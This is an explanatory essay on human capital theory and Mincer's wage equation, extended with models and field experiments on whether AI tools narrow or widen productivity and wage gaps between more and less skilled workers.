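# Human capital theory and the effect of AI tools on wage inequality

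## How human capital theory explains differences in pay

Human capital theory, a branch of labour economics, explains differences in pay by differences in past investment in skill. Human capital is knowledge and skill that raise what a person can produce and that take time or money to acquire, such as those gained from a nursing degree, an apprenticeship or ten years of handling insurance claims. The economists Gary Becker and Jacob Mincer gave the theory its modern form around 1960, and Mincer's wage equation has been a standard tool of labour research ever since. Now that AI tools have arrived in ordinary jobs, economists can also use the theory to study whether the pay gap between a more skilled and a less skilled worker will grow or shrink when both get the same tool.

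Whether a tool narrows a pay gap depends partly on how the gap is measured. If one worker earns $20 an hour, another earns $30, and the tool adds $5 to each wage, the gap is still $10, but it shrinks from 50 percent of the lower wage to 40 percent. Economists mostly care about proportions, so they use the natural logarithm of the wage, which turns equal proportions into equal distances. A difference of 0.01 in the logarithm is one log point, which is close to one percent when the change is small. In this example the gap falls from 41 log points to 34. To describe a whole workforce, economists use the variance of log wages, the 90-10 ratio (the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th), or the gap in average log wages between two groups, such as college graduates and workers with a high school diploma. These measures can move in different directions. For example, a tool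 could raise graduates' wages further above everyone else's while reducing the differences among graduates, which would widen the gap between the groups but might lower the overall variance.

### Skill as an investment

*Jacob Mincer, Experience and the Distribution of Earnings* (Chiswick, 2003) traces the human capital explanation of pay differences to Adam Smith, who included the difficulty and expense of learning a trade among the reasons some jobs pay more than others. Economists who studied the distribution of income made little use of the idea for most of the next two centuries. According to *Mincer's Overtaking Point and the Lifecycle Earnings Distribution* (Polachek, 2003), the leading theories before 1958 attributed income differences to luck, with random shocks accumulating over the years until some people were rich and others poor. Becker and Mincer instead explained these differences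 mostly by people's choices.

Most of the cost of investing in skills is the pay that the learner gives up. Suppose a person who could earn $40,000 a year spends one more year in school instead. If that year raises the person's pay by $4,000 in every later year of a long career, the investment yields about 10 percent a year, ignoring tuition. It is worthwhile for someone who can borrow at 6 percent but not for someone who pays 12. Becker's rule, as Chiswick reports it, is that people keep investing in themselves until the return on the last bit of skill equals the interest cost of the money that pays for it.

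Quick learners get a higher return from the same course, and people with cheaper access to funds face a lower cost, so both groups end up with more skill. In Becker's account, a wage gap therefore reflects both repayment for years spent learning and the advantages that made the learning cheaper or more productive.

### The schooling equation

In *Individual Acquisition of Earning Power*, a chapter of *Schooling, Experience, and Earnings*, Mincer (1974) turned the investment idea into an equation that researchers could estimate from survey data. He began with a simplified model in which the only cost of schooling is forgone earnings. Everybody works for the same number of years, n, after leaving school. Nobody learns more on the job, and earnings stay flat throughout each career.

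Write E(S) for the annual earnings of a person with S years of schooling, and r for the rate at which people discount the future, so that a dollar arriving t years from now is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. A career that starts in year S and ends in year S + n is then worth, at the moment when schooling would begin,

V(S) = E(S) × e^(−rS) × (1 − e^(−rn)) / r

A person who skips school altogether starts earning at once, and that career is worth

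V(0) = E(0) × (1 − e^(−rn)) / r

If the first figure were larger, more people would stay in school; if the second were larger, more would leave. So set them equal. The last factor appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves E(S) × e^(−rS) = E(0). Take logarithms:

**ln E(S) = ln E(0) + rS**

Each extra year of schooling raises earnings by the same proportion, r, regardless of career length. If r is 0.10, four years of college raise wages by 40 log points, or 49 percent.

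Heckman, Lochner and Todd (2005), in *Earnings Functions, Rates of Return and Treatment Effects*, point out that two quite different models lie behind this equation. In Mincer's 1958 model, people are identical and can all borrow at the same interest rate. Graduates' higher pay only compensates them for their years without pay, so r has to equal the interest rate. In this model, technology cannot permanently change the college pay gap, because any extra reward for graduates would draw more people into college until the gap fell back. In the 1974 model, people differ in talent and opportunity, r is the average return they get, and nothing forces it back to a fixed value. Most research since has used the second model, often without much attention to the difference.

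### Experience, and an example in dollars

Pay changes after school, so Mincer dropped the assumption that it stays flat. Workers keep investing in their skills on the job, either by spending part of the day learning or by taking a job that pays less and teaches more. They invest less as they get older because they have fewer years left to collect the return, a profitable investment is worth less if postponed, and an hour of learning costs more in lost earnings as their pay rises. They don't do all their learning in the first years because each additional piece of skill costs more the faster they try to learn. Yoram Ben-Porath worked out this timing formally in 1967.

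The mathematics is short. Suppose a new worker invests a share κ of earning capacity, and this share falls in a straight line to zero after T years. If the return on training is ρ, each year's investment raises capacity in the next year by ρ times the share. Adding up a series that shrinks in a straight line gives a curve that rises and then flattens, which is to say a term in X, the years of experience, minus a term in X². The wage equation becomes

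**ln E = a + rS + b₁X − b₂X²**

Heckman's (2023) lecture slides, *The Rate of Return to Schooling*, give b₁ as ρκ + ρκ/2T + κ/T and b₂ as ρκ/2T. The κ/T term in b₁ appears because workers take home more of what they can produce as they spend less of the day on learning.

Mincer (1974), in *Progress in Human Capital Analyses of the Distribution of Earnings*, fitted this equation to the 1959 earnings of more than 30,000 white American men outside farming and got

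ln E = 6.20 + 0.107S + 0.081X − 0.0012X²

Putting in 12 years of schooling for a high school graduate and 16 for a college graduate gives the following annual earnings, in 1959 dollars.

| Years of experience | High school graduate | College graduate | Gap in dollars | Gap in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,779 | $2,730 | $951 | 53 |
| 10 | $3,548 | $5,443 | $1,895 | 53 |
| 20 | $5,564 | $8,536 | $2,972 | 53 |
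| 30 | $6,864 | $10,530 | $3,666 | 53 |

Four years of schooling at 10.7 log points each raise pay by 42.8 log points, or 53 percent. This percentage lead is the same at every stage of the career, but the dollar gap nearly quadruples as pay rises with experience. Experience roughly doubles pay in the first decade and adds far less in the third. The dollar figures are lower than the averages in the same census, which were $5,280 and $8,600 after ten years, partly because high earners raise average pay more than they raise the average of log pay.

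For Mincer's estimates to fit the steep early rise in pay, new workers would have to invest 40 to 50 percent of their earning capacity in training. He called that figure "disturbingly high" and suspected that it partly reflected workers maturing, or a fault in the model's specification.

### From one career to the spread of wages

So far the equation describes a single career. Taking the variance of both sides across a workforce turns it into a theory of inequality. Mincer (1974), in *Schooling and Earnings*, wrote it for the simple schooling version as

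**var(ln E) = r² × var(S) + var(u)**

where u is everything about pay that schooling does not capture. Among the 3,689 men in his sample with six to ten years of experience, r came out at 0.133 and the variance of schooling at 7.9, a standard deviation of nearly three years. Schooling then accounts for 0.133² × 7.9, or 0.14, out of a total variance of 0.56. That is a quarter.

If every worker's schooling stays the same and r rises by a tenth, to 0.146, the schooling part grows by 21 percent, to 0.17, because r enters as a square. Workers have the same skills as before, but the market pays more for each year of schooling. Economists call what the market pays for one more unit of a skill its skill price, and they distinguish it from the amount of skill a worker has. The distinction matters for AI because a new technology can change a price in a few years, whereas the schooling of a workforce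 changes over decades, as younger people replace those who retire. Even in the 1960s, prices seem to have been the larger influence. Mincer reports that when Barry Chiswick compared inequality across regions, the return to schooling and the spread of schooling together explained over a third of the differences, and the return was apparently more important.

The formula assumes that everyone has the same r. If returns vary between people, independently of how much schooling they have, the formula gains a term equal to the variance of r multiplied by the square of average schooling, along with a smaller term. Average schooling in Mincer's sample was about 12 years, and 12 squared is 144, so even modest differences in returns between people add a lot to the variance. Mincer calculated that a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points in r could produce all the variance that schooling left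 unexplained in this group, and he treated that figure as an upper limit. AI could widen wage differences through this term without changing the average return, by raising the payoff to a degree for some graduates and lowering it for others.

The reason for looking only at men with six to ten years of experience is what Mincer called the overtaking point, when a worker who trains on the job catches up in pay with an equally schooled worker who does not. The trainee earns less before that point and more after it. If the trainee invests the same amount C every year at a rate of return r, then after j years the past investments bring in r × C × j a year, while the current one still costs C. These amounts are equal when j is 1/r, which is ten years at a return of 10 percent and eight years at 12.5 percent. If investment declines over time, the crossing comes sooner. Mincer put it at seven to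 nine years into the career. At that point, a worker's pay is what it would have been with schooling and no further training, so the effect of schooling should be clearest.

Schooling explained 33 percent of the variance of log earnings among men with seven to nine years of experience, but only around 7 percent among men with more than thirty. The variance was about 0.50 near the overtaking point and 0.68 in the whole sample. Differences in current training spread wages out before that point, and differences in accumulated training do so afterward. Polachek found the same U-shaped pattern of variance over years of experience in later data for the United States and at least seven other countries. Beginners earn less partly because they accept lower pay in exchange for training, so the pay gap between novices and veterans overstates how much less beginners can do.

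### How much Mincer accounted for

In Mincer's full 1959 sample, schooling alone explained 7 percent of the variance of log annual earnings. Adding experience and its square raised the share to 28.5 percent. When Mincer also added the number of weeks each man worked that year and used a more flexible form for schooling and experience, the share rose to 52.5 percent. Weeks worked differ from schooling and experience because they can reflect illness or a layoff as well as skill.

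The figure people remember is larger than the 28.5 percent. In *Summary and Agenda*, Mincer (1974) attributes half of all inequality in annual earnings to schooling and post-school investment together, or about 60 percent after a correction for school quality. Schooling explains a third of the variance at the overtaking point, and that variance is about three quarters of the total, so schooling accounts for a quarter of the total. The other quarter of the total is the extra variance found away from the overtaking point, which Mincer attributed to differences in on-the-job training. He had no data on that training, so the second quarter is an inference that assumes the theory is true, and a sceptic can reasonably stay with the 28.5 percent.

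By Mincer's most favourable estimate, human capital theory left roughly a third to two fifths of inequality unexplained. In *Introduction to "Schooling, Experience, and Earnings"*, Mincer (1974) attributed much of the remainder to unmeasured human capital and some of it to differences in the returns people get. He found ability hard to classify because a high test score might reflect parents' earlier investment in a child's skills or a knack for turning the same schooling into more output, and he could not separate the two with his data.

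### What the theory takes for granted

Several assumptions carry the argument from skill to pay, and AI tools put strain on each of them.

In a competitive market, pay equals marginal product, the extra output that a firm gets from one more unit of a worker's labour. Mincer treated earnings as the rent on a stock of skill, so the rent depends on what the skill produces. According to Polachek, Victor Fuchs noted in the foreword to Mincer's book that it did not cover unions, dominant employers, minimum wages or discrimination. Where these matter, a worker can produce more without being paid more.

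The equation treats skill as a single quantity with a single price. A year of law school and a year of engineering add the same amount to S and earn the same return, r. The equation therefore cannot represent a technology that lowers the value of one kind of knowledge and raises the value of another.

Skill also stays with its owner. According to Polachek, the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall rejected the idea of human capital as unrealistic because human beings are not for sale. A firm that wants the skill has to hire the person, which gives the person a claim on what the skill earns. Nobody gets that kind of claim from knowledge that a machine can store and copy.

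Mincer's method assumes that the relative prices of skills are stable. He had one census, so he used the pay of 50-year-olds in 1959 to estimate what a 25-year-old could expect to earn at 50. He knew this was a shortcut, and in *Age and Experience Profiles of Earnings* (Mincer, 1974) he compared it with data that followed the same age groups from 1956 to 1966. Their incomes had grown by some 20 to 30 percent a decade more than the census figures implied, but the curves of income by age had a similar shape. General growth doesn't undermine the method, since it raises everyone's pay, but a change in what one skill earns relative to another would.

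Finally, experience profiles are parallel across schooling levels, which is why the last column of the table above never changes. In Mincer's data, this was nearly true of weekly and hourly pay. For annual earnings, the profiles converged over men's careers, mainly because less educated men had worked fewer weeks when young.

All five concern what employers will pay for, and Mincer conceded in *Summary and Agenda* that critics might say he gave undue weight to the supply of skill and ignored demand. He answered that the equation records the joint outcome of supply and demand. That is fair, but a record of outcomes does not predict what happens when demand shifts. Models of the supply of and demand for graduates address that question.

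### Where the data part from the equation

Three decades later, Heckman and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the model. They used US census data from 1940 to 1990 to estimate the earnings of white and black men at each level of schooling, without assuming a shape for the earnings curves, and checked three of the model's predictions.

The first prediction was that experience profiles run parallel. For white men, the test rejected this in every census except those of 1940 and 1950. It was rejected even in the 1960 census, which Mincer himself had used, although the profiles there still looked roughly parallel. By 1980 and 1990 they were plainly converging. For black men, the test rejected parallel profiles only in 1980 and 1990, but the samples were much smaller, so the earlier passes are weaker evidence. The second prediction, that every year of schooling adds the same proportion to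 pay, failed in all six censuses for both groups. The third, the U-shaped variance, held up well from 1960 onwards.

Heckman and colleagues also objected to calling r the rate of return to schooling. It is a rate of return only if there is no tuition, no income tax, no unpleasantness in studying and no difference in the length of careers, in addition to the conditions that the data had just rejected. Otherwise it is a price, the rate at which the market raises pay for an extra year of schooling. The distinction matters to a teenager deciding about college, who needs to know the return, but not to someone measuring how unequal wages are, because the variance formula works with a price. The failure of the second prediction is a problem for the formula, because a single r can no longer represent the reward to both the tenth and the sixteenth year of schooling.

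Chiswick cites a more favourable review from 2000 by Thomas Lemieux, who looked at the alternatives and judged the equation a "parsimonious and relatively accurate" description of how pay varies with schooling and experience. Both verdicts can be right, because the equation describes wages at one date reasonably well but has done badly as a theory of how wages behave when the labour market is changing. The censuses that fit it worst come from the decades when relative wages were shifting.

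Another objection is that schooling might raise pay without raising skill. The economist Michael Spence made the classic version of this argument in the 1970s. Employers cannot see ability directly, but able people find school easier, so a diploma signals that its holder was already able. The regression would give the same result whether schooling raised skill or only signaled ability.

Mincer addressed the signalling objection in a footnote. He reasoned that if a diploma were only a credential, its link with pay should be strongest at hiring, before the employer has seen the person work. In his data the link was about as strong after seven to nine years as at the start, and a study that followed more than 1,500 men found that the share of variance in pay explained by schooling rose from 16 percent in the first year of work to 24 percent after ten. This counts against the crudest version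 of signalling, but less against the version in which schooling goes along with real ability, because the link would also strengthen if employers gradually discovered and rewarded ability. Work without an employer to impress provides better evidence. Polachek cites a study by Subal Kumbhakar of 296 farming households in West Bengal, which found that education raised farm output. So schooling does teach something useful, at least to farmers. This evidence does not settle how much of the return to schooling, r, comes from teaching and how much from sorting.

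When two workers use the same AI tool, its effect on the pay gap between them depends on why the more skilled one earns more. If the higher pay comes from knowledge learned in a course, and the tool now gives that knowledge to anyone who asks, employers should pay less for it and the gap should narrow. If the degree mainly signaled that its holder was quick and persistent, the premium could survive, because the tool supplies neither quality even though it supplies much of what the course taught.

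## When a tool narrows or widens the gap between two workers

Mincer's wage equation has no term for tools, so its constant absorbs the effect of whatever equipment people use. To find out how an AI tool changes the gap between two workers, we have to add the tool to the underlying relationship between skill and output. This section assumes that both workers do the same job with the same tool, and that pay is proportional to output, as it would be in a competitive market. If employers keep part of the gain, the results below still hold for output but not necessarily for pay.

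### The substitution rule

Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, describe an occupation that produces reports from software and analysts' hours, and they combine the two with a constant-elasticity function, a standard device in economics. The same function works for a single worker. Write h for the worker's skill and A for the quality of the tool, and give the two equal weight:

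**Y = (½h^m + ½A^m)^(1/m), where m = 1 − 1/σ**

Y is output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. Steele and Cruz give the example of translation software that replaces a human interpreter at a public event. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like an anesthesiologist and the equipment that monitors the patient. When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes the square root of h × A, known as the Cobb-Douglas form.

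Now improve the tool by one percent. Differentiating the logarithm of output with respect to the logarithm of A gives the percentage by which the worker's output rises:

**percentage gain = A^m / (h^m + A^m) = 1 / (1 + (h/A)^m)**

The two workers differ only in h, so the sign of m determines whether the gap narrows or widens. When σ is above 1, m is positive and (h/A)^m grows with skill, so the more skilled worker gains less in percentage terms and the percentage gap narrows. When σ is below 1, m is negative, the more skilled worker gains more, and the gap widens. When σ equals 1, both workers gain half a percent and the gap does not change.

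Take two workers with skills of 1 and 2 and a tool that improves from 1 to 4.

| Elasticity | Tool quality | Output, skill 1 | Output, skill 2 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.60 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.25 | 2.91 | 1.30 | 0.66 |

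At an elasticity of 2, m is ½, so the less skilled worker goes from (½ + ½)² = 1 to (½ + 1)² = 2.25. The ratio between the two workers falls from 1.46 to 1.30 (38 to 26 log points). At an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.67 (29 to 51 log points).

A tool of unlimited quality would bring the ratio down to 1 in the first case. In the second case, the ratio would rise towards 2, the ratio of the two workers' skills. With complements, skill limits output, so the weaker worker can never produce more than 2 and the stronger never more than 4, however good the tool gets.

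### Percentages and dollars

Suppose each unit of output pays $20 an hour, and the elasticity is 2. The improved tool raises the less skilled worker's pay from $20 to $45, or 125 percent, and the more skilled worker's from $29.14 to $58.28, or 100 percent. The less skilled worker gains more in percentage terms but less in dollars, $25 compared with $29.14, so the dollar gap between them grows from $9.14 to $13.28.

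The last column of the table grows at every elasticity because the function has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both skill and tool doubles output. In any such function with two inputs, a better tool raises what an extra unit of skill produces, unless the two are perfect substitutes. In that case output is ½h + ½A, so the tool adds the same amount to everyone and the dollar gap does not change, as with the two workers on $20 and $30 who each gained $5. In this model a tool can shrink the percentage gap but never the dollar gap. Two researchers studying the same tool could therefore report opposite effects on inequality if one measured the gap in percentages and the other in units of output.

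The elasticity also affects how much the employer needs the worker. Steele and Cruz start with 10 units of each input and an output of 10, then double the efficiency of the technology. Output rises to 13.3 when the elasticity is 0.5 and to 14.8 when it is 5. The gain is larger when the inputs are close substitutes because it depends less on the human input, and for the same reason they expect firms to displace more workers in that case. A tool that narrows the pay gap between two colleagues may therefore also threaten both their jobs.

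Labour economists more often use the elasticity for a different pair of inputs. *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (Acemoglu and Autor, 2023) sets out the canonical model, in which the inputs are two groups of workers, typically college and high school graduates, and each group has a technology that multiplies its labour. In that model, an elasticity above 1 means that technology favouring college graduates widens the gap, whereas here it means that the tool narrows the gap. The results differ because the technology in the canonical model multiplies the college graduates' own work, while the tool here supplies something that would otherwise have to come from the worker's skill.

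### A tool for one part of the job

Under the constant-elasticity function, every worker uses the tool, even one who would do better without it. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2026) let workers ignore the tool. In their model, a job consists of two tasks, each worker has a separate skill level for each task, and the worker delegates a task only when the tool is better at it. The skill applied to each task is therefore the worker's or the tool's, whichever is greater.

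In a simple example, a senior analyst has a skill of 3 at drafting reports and 6 at advising clients, while a junior has 1 and 2. Each worker's output is Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, so it is the square root of the product of the two skills. A drafting tool is then introduced and keeps improving, while people still do all the advising.

| Tool's drafting skill | Senior's output | Junior's output | Difference | Ratio |
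|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(3 × 6) = 4.24 | √(1 × 2) = 1.41 | 2.83 | 3.00 |
| 3 | √(3 × 6) = 4.24 | √(3 × 2) = 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.73 |
| 6 | √(6 × 6) = 6.00 | √(6 × 2) = 3.46 | 2.54 | 1.73 |
| 12 | √(12 × 6) = 8.49 | √(12 × 2) = 4.90 | 3.59 | 1.73 |

Until the tool reaches 3, only the junior has any use for it, so the difference in output shrinks. Past 3, both use it and draft equally well, but better drafts are worth more to the senior, who still gives better advice. The difference starts to grow again, and once the tool passes about 7.5, the difference is larger than it was before the tool existed. The ratio of the senior's output to the junior's falls from 3 to 1.73, the square root of 6/2, and then stays there.

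The ratio stays constant because of the Cobb-Douglas form. Once both workers have handed over drafting, each combines the tool with a personal skill at advising, as in the previous model, so the substitution rule applies again. If the elasticity between the two tasks is 0.5, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.67 as the tool goes from 1 to 3, but rises back to 2 when the tool reaches 6 and approaches 3 as the tool improves further. If the elasticity is 2, the ratio keeps falling, to 1.77 when the tool is at 3 and 1.61 when it is at 6.

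If a tool for advising also reached 6, both analysts would produce 6 and the gap would disappear, because neither one's skill would affect the result. Benzell and Myers find that the gap closes fastest when tools improve at the same pace across tasks, and that uneven progress tends to preserve or widen it. They add that every job includes some work that no tool does, and workers will still differ in how well they do it.

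An experiment that gives workers one version of a tool measures its effect on the output gap at only one level of quality, and that effect can reverse as the tool improves. Most experiments with generative AI have found that it narrows the gap. Benzell and Myers suggest this is because the tools were better than the weakest participants but not yet better than the strongest. If they are right, those findings are a poor guide to how later versions of the same tools will affect the gap.

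### Workers who are good at different things

The senior analyst was better at both tasks. Suppose instead that one worker has a skill of 6 at statistics and 1 at writing, and a colleague has 1 at statistics and 3 at writing. Without tools, the statistician produces √6, or 2.45, and the writer √3, or 1.73. If both get a writing tool with a skill of 2, the statistician uses it and rises to 3.46. The writer is better than the tool, so doesn't use it and stays at 1.73. The difference in output grows from 0.72 to 1.73, and the ratio from 1.41 to 2.

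Like the drafting tool at its first stage, this tool outperforms only one of the two workers, but it widens the gap immediately because that worker was already ahead. A statistics tool narrows the gap at first. At a skill of 2, it raises the writer to √(2 × 3), or 2.45, level with the statistician. Any further improvement in the tool puts the writer ahead and reopens the gap in the other direction. A researcher who compared only the size of the gap before and after might see no change and miss that the two workers had swapped places.

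Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between the mathematics and verbal scores of 1,618 Americans on college admission tests. The correlation ranged from between 0.3 and 0.5 in fields such as legal services to nearly 0.8 in others, and they found no industry or occupation where it was negative. Earlier research that they review found negative correlations, between −0.4 and −0.6, for social and manual skills. So a gap that narrows and then widens looks more likely in office work that draws on general cognitive skill than in jobs that combine dealing with people and working with one's hands.

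Firms tend to hire people of similar overall ability, and when two people with equal output have different strengths, the one who is better at the first task must be worse at the second. Benzell and Myers show that under strict assumptions (workers sort perfectly by output, and each worker's output multiplies that of the others) the correlation between the two skills is negative inside every firm, even if it is positive in the population. Real firms are less strictly sorted, but an experiment inside one company could still find the opposite effect on the gap between workers from one that recruited from the whole labour market, even with the same tool and tasks.

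These examples also assume that both workers have the same job, and Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, thinks this assumption matters a good deal. At a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos while a partner manages clients and develops strategy. If AI is good at drafting, an experiment that gives both of them the same memo to write may find that the associate improves more. That result doesn't show what happens to their pay, since the firm may ask associates for fewer memos. People can also move to other tasks in response. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, model how workers spread themselves across tasks. In their model, wage inequality comes from workers crowding into a narrow set of tasks, while productivity suffers most from tasks that too few people do. As tools improve, inequality and productivity can rise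 together or diverge.

### The cost of checking

Benzell and Myers also assume that everyone gets the same benefit from a given tool, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. AI output contains errors, and finding them takes knowledge. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who talked through a data-analysis task while working with an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The experts questioned the agent's output, while the novices pasted and accepted it. Twenty people are too few to establish how common this is, but the behaviour is easy to model.

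Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, do so. Their worker can do a task alone, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result, redoing the task whenever the check reveals an error. In the example they plot, a worker alone gets 75 percent of tasks right and the AI gets 65 percent. If the worker delegates everything and catches a share q of the AI's errors, the share of correct work is

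0.65 + 0.35 × q × 0.75

A worker who never checks the AI's output scores 65 percent, worse than without AI. Catching 38 percent of the errors brings the score back to 75, and catching 90 percent raises it to 89. Two workers who were equally good before the tool can therefore perform very differently with it, because checking now matters. Neither of the earlier models can produce this result, since in both, workers with identical skills perform equally well whatever tool they get.

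In the model, delegating without checking can be rational for a worker even if the work gets worse, because the worker bears the effort of checking while the employer bears much of the harm from mistakes. The gain from delegating is also proportional to how much the worker delegates, so the best choice is to delegate either everything or nothing. Near the point where these two choices are equally good, a tiny difference in the ability to check can lead one worker to delegate everything while a nearly identical colleague keeps working by hand.

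Hidalgo-Pérez (2026), in *The AI-Driven Skill Premium*, takes this idea through to wages. Here the worker's own knowledge, h, determines whether AI is a complement or a poor substitute. With mature AI and the paper's baseline settings, the net benefit of the tool is

**benefit = 0.8 − 0.5 / (h + 0.08)**

The 0.8 is the most the tool could add, and the rest is the effort of checking, which falls as knowledge rises. A senior worker with h of 0.70 gets a benefit of +0.16. For a junior with h of 0.15, the benefit is −1.37, because checking would take away far more than the tool adds. The benefit is zero at h = 0.545, which Hidalgo-Pérez places at about the 40th percentile of expertise within an occupation. The worker's wage is proportional to h × (1 + adoption × benefit × practice), where "adoption" is how far the firm builds AI into this worker's job and "practice" is the worker's skill at directing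 it. Firms adopt AI only for workers above the threshold, so it raises pay only for those who already know more.

The threshold depends heavily on the 0.5. If errors were easier to spot and this number fell to 0.3, the threshold would drop to 0.295. At 0.7 it would rise to 0.795, and the senior worker in the example would be better off without the tool. Hidalgo-Pérez argues that the move from chatbots to AI agents raises the number, since a long chain of steps done out of sight is harder to check than a single reply. If so, early chatbots could have helped novices most and later agents could help experts most, even though agents are the better tool. This is still a hypothesis, because the paper calibrates the checking cost and does not measure it.

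Its inequality figures also come from simulations, which follow two workers for ten years. One can spend half of their working time learning, while the other has too little money and time to spend more than 8 percent. The ratio of their wages rises from 1.33 to 2.12, as the first worker's pay rises by about 14 percent and the second's falls by 29 percent. Most of the increase in the wage gap comes from the assumptions about learning. The second worker's knowledge decays from 0.60 to 0.43, falling below the threshold after 2.6 years, and the ratio of the two workers' knowledge alone rises from 1.33 to 1.87.

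Another set of runs, in which the weaker worker starts with less knowledge, supports the same conclusion. The wage ratio after ten years is 2.7 without a checking cost, 3.0 with one, and 3.1 in the full model. Hidalgo-Pérez writes that the new mechanisms more than double the ratio relative to a standard model, but the increase in these runs is about 15 percent. The model gives a good reason why a tool might favour experts, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

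### Where the tool enters Mincer's equation

All this can be translated back into Mincer's terms. Suppose each year of schooling raises skill by a fixed proportion g. In the constant-elasticity model, a one percent rise in skill raises output by h^m / (h^m + A^m) percent, which is whatever the tool's share leaves over. The return to schooling is then

**r = g × h^m / (h^m + A^m)**

If g is 20 percent and a worker's skill and the tool's quality are both 1, r is 10 percent, close to what Mincer estimated. If the tool's quality rises to 4, r falls to 6.7 percent when the elasticity is 2, stays at 10 percent when it is 1, and rises to 16 percent when it is 0.5. The schooling part of wage variance depends on the square of r, so even if workers' schooling didn't change, that part would fall by more than half in the first case and grow to about two and a half times its size in the last. Except at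 an elasticity of 1, r also varies with the worker's skill, so the equation can no longer use a single rate for everyone.

Espinal Maya (2026), in *Augmented Human Capital*, makes a similar point with a richer model. It separates routine cognitive skill, which AI replaces, from skills such as contextual judgment, which AI amplifies. The model adds terms to Mincer's wage equation that let the rewards to the two kinds of skill move in opposite directions as AI spreads. If nobody uses AI, the equation reduces to Mincer's.

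Becker's investment rule and Mincer's equation both leave out the tool's quality, the effort of checking its output, and σ, so they are compatible with AI tools that narrow pay gaps and with ones that widen them. Whether a tool narrows or widens the gap depends on how it combines with the skill in question. Researchers can test this most directly by giving the same tool to novices and experts and measuring what each produces.

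## What experiments found about whose output rises most

Customer support was one of the first jobs in which economists could watch novices and experts use the same AI tool at work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied about 5,000 people who answered customers' questions by chat for a large business-software company. An AI assistant, built on an early model from OpenAI's GPT family, followed each conversation and suggested replies that the worker could send, change or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who did not yet have it.

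A later version of *Generative AI at Work*, based on 5,172 workers, reports that problems solved per hour rose by 15 percent on average. The least experienced and least skilled workers solved about 30 percent more. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. If the output of the most experienced workers had not changed, a 30 percent gain for the least experienced would have narrowed the output gap between the two groups by 26 log points.

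With the assistant, people two months into the job did as well as people without it who had more than six months on the job. In Mincer's terms, the tool raised the early part of the experience profile, at least for output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this happened because the model learned tacit knowledge from examples of good and bad conversations and passed it on to beginners. Tacit knowledge is the judgment that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. The chat transcripts fit this explanation, since weaker workers began to write more like stronger ones.

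Three other early experiments found the same pattern among professionals. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang tested business writing, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested management consulting, and Kevin Cui and colleagues tested software development. The table gives their results, mostly as summarised by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*

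| Study | Participants | Tool | Average effect | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 444 college-educated professionals | ChatGPT, around its launch | Quality up 0.45 standard deviations, time down 0.83 | People who wrote worse without it |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group | GPT-4, 2023 | 12.2 percent more tasks, done 25.1 percent faster | Weaker half up 43 percent, stronger half up 17 |
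| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three companies | GitHub Copilot as autocomplete, from 2022 | 26 percent more tasks completed | Less experienced developers |

The difference between the consultants' gains of 43 and 17 percent narrows the gap between them by about 20 log points. The coding experiments took place at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. According to MIT Sloan, the less experienced developers were also more likely to adopt the tool. Benzell and Myers list ten studies that measured generative AI's effect on inequality between workers. Seven found that it narrowed the gap, including studies of advertising copy, legal work and taxi driving.

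A gap can also narrow because the best workers get worse. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, ran a randomized experiment with support workers on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. The AI assistant, which Alibaba built in 2023 on its Qwen models, diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. On average it shortened chats and raised customer ratings, but customers were just as likely to return with the same problem.

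The researchers divided the workers into five groups by their earlier ratings. Ratings rose among the weaker workers and fell in the top group, whose customers also came back more often. Taobao's staff handle several chats at once, and when the top performers used the assistant, they spent longer away from each customer and took longer to reply. The gap in ratings therefore narrowed partly because the top group did worse, which a firm would miss if it looked only at the average or only at the gap.

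### The gap between education groups

The people in each of these studies had the same job and usually similar qualifications, so we can learn little from the results about the gap between people with and without higher education, which is what Mincer's r measures. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited participants outside firms, and 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 took part online between September and November 2025. The lower-education group had 520 people, who had at least finished high school but had completed less than half of any further degree. The other 654 had more education.

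Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance store. They had to read a report with a figure and a table, work out the cause of the problem and write a reply proposing a solution. A randomly chosen half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Scores are in standard deviations from the average of the lower-education group without AI.

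| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower education | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Higher education | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | |

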